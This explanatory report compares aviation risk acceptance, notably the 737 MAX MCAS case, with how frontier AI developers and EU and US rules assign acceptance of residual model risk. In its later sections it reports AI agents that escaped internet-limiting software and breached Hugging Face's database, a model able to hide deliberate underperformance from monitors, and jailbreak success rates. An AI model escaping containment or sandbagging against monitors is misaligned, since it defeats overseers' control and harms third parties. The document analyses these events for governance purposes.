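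An acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration and way of operating, according to a second NDIA briefing. Suppose a program manager accepts a medium risk of landing gear collapse on a transport aircraft. The Air Force then starts landing it on rough airstrips with heavier loads, and analysts raise the risk to serious. The first acceptance does not cover these flights, so the program executive officer has to make a new decision, with the users' agreement.

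### Who sets the line for an airline

In its guidance on the risk matrix, ICAO calls acceptability "always a business, executive decision" and leaves the criteria to each organisation. For example, an airline might accept the risk of an unlikely event with minor effects only if its own safety review board formally agrees. The airline may have to tell its regulator what it decided.

The airline makes these decisions within limits set by regulation. The aircraft's design has to meet certification rules, including the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. The airline needs a regulator's approval to operate, and it may not fly an aircraft it knows is unairworthy, however small its managers consider the risk. If the regulator orders weekly landing-gear inspections, the airline may inspect more often but not less often.

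These limits also depend on inspectors to enforce them. In March 2026, a senior government auditor told Congress that the FAA had too few inspectors to complete all its required inspections easily, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026). The agency sometimes inspected by video instead of in person. When inspectors visit less often, safety depends more on the limit the airline has set for itself.

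### How Boeing underrated a software fault

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

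The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Certification rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. They also allow a single fault to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so Boeing could not have relied on one sensor if it had classed the activation as catastrophic.

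The lower class rested on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to a similar tail malfunction within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. It also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had to deal with a system they did not know about.

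Even a small share of slow pilots would have put the design far outside the target. Suppose false activations happened as often as the rules allow for a major failure, and 99 crews in 100 recovered:

1/100,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per flight hour

The aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the target for a catastrophic failure.

During flight testing, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail, but it did not repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures or update the limits in its hazard table. It had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that none of this had broken the rules, and the FAA's own review soon agreed.

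Regulators might have caught these mistakes, but the FAA lets authorised Boeing employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors also found that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were independent enough, HSToday reports.

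Within the FAA, staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News. When the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, its officials in effect accepted a risk that Boeing had described to them incorrectly.

### The forecast of 15 more crashes

After the first crash, the FAA had a much better idea of the danger. The House committee's report gives the sequence:

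1. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.
2. Eight days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond to this kind of malfunction.
3. On 3 December, FAA staff prepared a risk analysis. They estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The forecast covered 30 years and an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft.
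4. On 11 December, the Corrective Action Review Board in Seattle considered the analysis. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.
5. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Nobody at the FAA proposed to accept 15 crashes, because they expected a fix within months. The forecast can be converted into a rough risk for those months. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. About 400 aircraft would fly for seven months before the fix:

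400 × 7/12 ÷ 9,600 = 0.024

On this estimate, the chance of another crash before July was about 1 in 40. That is a very high risk for an airliner, but it sounds much less alarming than 15 crashes, which may help explain why the flights continued.

The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about 1 in 5. The FAA had little basis for choosing between these figures. HSToday reported in 2023 that the agency's auditors had later found it lacked numerical data on how pilots react to abnormal situations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered the one-in-100 figure far too optimistic, given what had happened to Boeing's test pilot. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

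It is still unclear who accepted this risk. Ali Bahrami was the FAA's associate administrator for aviation safety, and an official of that rank may accept high risks under the present order. He told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details of the analysis. When they said that the FAA had decided the changes could wait, he answered, "Yes, we did." He defended the decision by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things. The FAA refused to tell the committee which of its leaders had known about the forecast.

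The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report and judged the FAA harshly. The inspector general was milder in a 2023 review, finding that the agency's steps after the crashes were in line with its usual process. If so, that process allowed the FAA to let flights continue after such a forecast without making clear which senior official had accepted the risk.

The FAA did not ground the MAX until three days after the second crash. FAA engineers had suggested a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days if nobody fixed the aircraft, according to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*. The December forecast, spread over 387 aircraft in the same way, implied a chance of less than 1 percent.

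Managers had not reviewed the engineers' estimate, because they lacked detailed flight data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* disputes that the managers overruled anyone. It quotes the auditors, who found that officials wanted better data and that early information suggested MCAS might not be to blame. But the aircraft kept flying while the officials waited, so the lack of data favoured accepting the risk. Under the ALARP test, missing data would have counted against the organisation that wanted to continue.

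### What changed after the crashes

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once for each high-angle event. The FAA itself checked whether the new design complied with the rules, rather than delegating that work to Boeing, and cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It limits delegation, strengthens the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work, and adds safety reporting requirements. The Act gave the FAA 60 days to issue a policy on appeals against certification decisions, but the final version took effect only in January 2023, about two years after the Act, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

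The Act also ordered a study of the FAA's method for analysing risks to airliners in service. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that FAA decision makers compared a single best estimate with the limit and did not fully consider the range of uncertainty around that estimate. A risk estimated to be just below the limit could therefore be accepted even though it might well be above it. In such cases, the study suggested collecting more data or giving more weight to backups and safety margins.

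The study also found no documented independent review of the risk analyses or the decisions based on them, and recommended that the FAA examine how to introduce one. The researchers could not apply their criticisms to the MAX forecast because FAA managers declined to discuss it with them.

In 2023, the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the agency agreed. The FAA's new risk order, signed that September, defines for the first time when a risk is accepted. Under the order, a manager who lets an operation continue has accepted its risk.

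Under the order, a similar decision would not necessarily go to a more senior official, because a fault in an airliner's software might stay within the Aviation Safety office, where the three tiers would not apply. The FAA may also delegate risk acceptance for airworthiness directives, its mandatory orders to correct unsafe aircraft. But a high risk that affects a whole part of the industry normally has to go into an agency-wide tracking system, with monthly reports to safety managers, so senior officials should be more likely to learn of it.

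Stricter certification also doesn't guarantee that a factory builds each aircraft as designed. In October 2024, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* found those processes ineffective. The 2026 audit of the smoke cases raised a problem closer to the one in 2018. The FAA's own accident investigators complained that the agency's risk assessment "relied too heavily on human judgement" and might not be conservative enough.

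## Who accepts residual risk at an AI developer

A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and more senior FAA officials decide on larger risks. A frontier AI developer decides for itself whether a new model's residual risk is acceptable. The chief executive or an internal council usually makes that decision, and the EU's AI Office receives the reasons at about the time the model goes on sale.

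### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about who accepts residual risk. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the following steps for a release:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and assesses the residual risk.
2. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.
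3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The advisory group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision when the group needs one. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI explains by saying the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents the group from blocking a release by never reaching a conclusion, but it also lets the chief executive go ahead before the group has reached one. Other employees can report suspected violations of the framework and ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, but they have no vote.

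The group also needs staff to produce the evidence it reviews. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its current policy as similar, but the 2026 rewrite added a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also plans to have at least one "disinterested" outside expert review, but not approve, its Risk Reports.

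Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company launches a model that has reached a critical capability level. It does not specify which body. An earlier version gave three of Google's internal councils as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability.

Unlike the FAA's three tiers, none of these arrangements ensures that the largest risks get the most senior approval. OpenAI's chief executive decides on both High and Critical models, and the two levels differ only in when the safeguards have to be in place. Anthropic does require more senior approval for some decisions, but the trigger is the kind of argument the company uses. Its executives could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe themselves if they justified it by the model's benefits alone, while a 1 in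 100,000 chance would go to the board if the justification relied on what competitors were doing, which is a sensible reason for extra scrutiny.

A chief executive also answers for the product's success. OpenAI estimates that its newest monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A chief executive who decides whether a model is safe enough without such monitoring would also benefit from saving that money. But they can also delay a launch or pay for another safeguard, and the FAA wants the managers who accept risk to have that kind of authority. Airline executives have the same conflict of interest, but they make decisions within limits set by a regulator.

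### Four responsibilities under the Code

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Samwald and colleagues also describe an arrangement that counts as sufficient if it suits the company's risks. Smaller companies may use a simpler one.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the suggested arrangement |
|---|---|---|
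| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including by assessing risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
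| Assurance | Telling the board or council whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

This separates the assessment of a risk from the business that creates it, much as the FAA bars analysts from accepting the risks they estimate. But risk acceptance is not one of the four responsibilities. If the chief risk officer considers a model's biological risk too high and the head of product disagrees, the Code gives neither of them the final say, so the company's own rules determine who decides.

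In Europe, OpenAI makes its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the Code, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. But for details of who decides on a release, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, which gives the decision to the chief executive. OpenAI does not explain whether the subsidiary's directors could stop a European release that the chief executive had approved.

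The Code also gives some support to employees who object. Signatories must promote a "healthy risk culture", and one sign of this is not dismissing, demoting or suing staff who report systemic risks to the authorities in good faith.

### The AI Office is told, not asked

In the Model Report, a signatory must give its justification, state the conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision (Measure 7.2). In its framework, it must describe in advance any process by which governments or others can influence such decisions. A company can comply by stating that no such process exists. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek advice from outside experts.

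The deadlines show how little time the AI Office has before a release.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| The developer's framework | Within 5 business days of its internal approval, which must come at least 2 weeks before the model goes on the market |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Model Report, if delayed | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime |

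The office therefore has at least a week to read the acceptance criteria but may not see how the developer applied them until release day. Measure 7.7 lets the developer delay the full report only if the office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the detailed test results and the outside evaluators' reports. If a developer released a model on 3 September 2026 and used the whole delay, the full report would be due on 24 September, so the office would have the developer's reasons for three weeks without most of the supporting evidence.

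This procedure does not require the AI Office to reply. A developer that has sent its report on time can release the model without waiting for anyone to read it, so an objection would arrive after people had started using the model. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot retrieve those copies, whereas it can switch off a model that runs on its own computers.

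### What the Commission can do after release

The Commission's powers under the AI Act mostly come into play once a model is on the market. In a typical case, it could use them in this order:

1. Under Article 91, it requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of scientists that advises the office can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.
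3. The office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises legally binding.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require safeguards if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine a developer that refuses. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum of 3 percent would be €600 million.

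These powers are strong, and a developer that expects the Commission to use them has a reason to be careful beforehand. But the Commission has to establish its concern while the model is already earning money, and an investigation could take longer than the few months for which a frontier model remains its developer's best.

### What reopens a decision

An acceptance under the Code lasts only as long as its justification. Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Examples include:

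- One of the conditions the developer listed in advance has come true.
- The model has gained abilities, for example through further training or access to new tools.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better tests have shown that the original assessment was probably wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before it releases the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time". It must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless, for example, a better model will replace that model within a month. If the new assessment finds the risk unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary under Measure 4.2, and add safeguards.

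The developer is usually the first to know when one of these things happens, and it also judges whether the justification still holds. The FAA can reopen a question about an aircraft by ordering inspections, even if the manufacturer thinks the existing analysis is sound. The Commission can do something similar for a model, but only with the powers above.

### Whether OpenAI reopened its decisions after the Hugging Face attack

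The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case because the breach was serious and OpenAI has published a lot about its response. The agents that carried it out ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) explains that, to measure how well the models could hack, it had reduced their refusals and left out the filters it uses for customers. The agents found an unknown flaw in the software meant to limit their internet access, and eventually took the test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

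OpenAI was not monitoring the prototype during the test. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. By the FAA's definition, whoever allowed the test accepted its risk. It is unclear whether OpenAI's framework required anyone to make that decision formally. The framework requires safeguards during development only for a Critical model, and OpenAI had not classed the prototype as Critical.

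The table shows what OpenAI did next and whom it named as responsible in its announcements.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Who it named |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed its models' role and described its review | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversaw the review |
| 28 July | Reported that it had deactivated the prototype | Nobody for this decision; the committee and the Safety Advisory Group would receive the review's findings |
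| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold | Nobody |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Nobody |
| 1 September | Classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | Nobody |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra | Nobody |

OpenAI revisited its decisions about development, stopping some work and allowing individual workloads to resume only after checking them, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If its monitors now raise a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is useful because it prevents a risk from continuing by default while people argue about the evidence, as one did with the 737 MAX.

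It is harder to tell who made the larger decisions. The framework assigns them to the chief executive or a designee, but in the announcements OpenAI writes only that "we" paused, restarted or released something. OpenAI did not say in either September announcement whether the committee and the advisory group had finished reviewing the incident.

A serious incident involving a model can be a reason to update its report under Measure 7.6. OpenAI argued that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack. It found in its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, that the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in the version customers use. If so, OpenAI had some reason to leave its decision to release GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged, although it had designed both the safeguards and the tests. It did not announce a withdrawal of Sol, and these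 documents do not show whether it sent the AI Office an updated report.

The prototype exposes a gap in the Code. A signatory may develop or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, but it has to send a Model Report only for a model it places on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so the AI Office would not have received a report on it, although it was one of the models behind the attack. The duty to report serious incidents applies only after an incident has happened.

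Outsiders also became involved late, and their assignment was limited. OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. The assignment therefore left out the period when somebody could have stopped the tests. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August to demand more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena.

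OpenAI released Astra with known residual risks. In the company's tests, the model refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for Sol, so 8.5 percent still got past this layer of protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from monitors when testers told it to, and that the company had become less able to monitor the model's reasoning. OpenAI considered these risks acceptable with its other safeguards in place. In April 2025, it had written that it expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it approved Astra under the old version while still working on the revision.

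### Should an outsider have to agree?

The people an AI model might harm have not agreed to the risk, and many of them will never use the model. The US military needs the agreement of a users' representative before it accepts a serious or high risk, but an AI developer doesn't need anyone to agree on behalf of the people exposed. An elected government could at least claim to represent some of them.

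The developer also keeps most of the gains from a release while others bear most of the possible losses. Suppose a release would earn a company $50 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the release is a bad bargain for society if the company's earnings are the only benefit. But if the company has only $10 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $10 million, which leaves it an expected gain of $40 million. Even an honest executive who considered only the company's interests would approve the release. Making the company liable for all the damage would not fix this, because it could pay at most $10 billion.

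The developers accept part of this argument. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually determine whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents to be mandatory before any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused could continue. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as aviation's would be difficult. A month later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed strengthening public institutions so that they could evaluate models before release. OpenAI's wording covers only evaluation, not the power to refuse a model.

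One objection is that few people have the skills to judge these models. Suppose ten developers each released four models a year, and each review took ten specialists six weeks. A regulator would need 2,400 specialist-weeks a year, or about 50 full-time staff. That is few for a government agency, but AI companies want to hire the same people. Reviewers are already stretched across companies. METR, for example, has examined both OpenAI's incident and Anthropic's Risk Reports. In November, it also joined OpenAI's pilot *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which researchers from four outside organisations evaluate the company's models and safeguards on site.

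Speed is a more serious problem. Developers update their models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide which changes needed fresh approval. Requiring it for too many changes would make companies wait months for permission to fix a dangerous flaw, while requiring it for too few might soon leave people using a model very different from the approved one. Delaying new models can also be dangerous, because defenders use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. An official who would take the blame for a disaster, but not for delaying a useful model, might be too cautious.

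Regulatory approval can also make it less clear who is responsible. After an accident, the developer could cite the regulator's signature, and the regulator could cite the developer's evidence. The 737 MAX showed that a person can sign a required approval without knowing what the risk is. This is a good argument for giving regulators their own tests and experts, but a weaker one against approval, since a manufacturer remains responsible for its aircraft after the FAA certifies them.

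A regulator could reduce the first two problems by reviewing only the most dangerous models, much as the FAA reserves its most senior officials for high risks. The developer of such a model might submit its report 30 days before release and go ahead unless the regulator objected. The regulator would need enough staff to read the reports in that time, because otherwise a lack of objection would mean very little.

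### Bills before the US Congress

American legislators have proposed going further than the EU. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
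|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to aircraft certification, because the developer would have to wait for approval. If the government only had the power to block a model, the developer could start selling it while the government was slow or undecided. The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

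Anthropic has circulated a weaker bill of its own, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be very hard when experts disagree by a factor of 100 or more about its likelihood. The government would bear the burden of proof, whereas Anthropic recommends in its own policy that developers make a strong argument for safety.

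Approval before release would also leave some of the risk uncovered. OpenAI's prototype did its damage during an internal test, and the company had no plans to sell it. Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would have been more likely to notice the warning signs, provided they could see the test logs and had the authority to stop a test.
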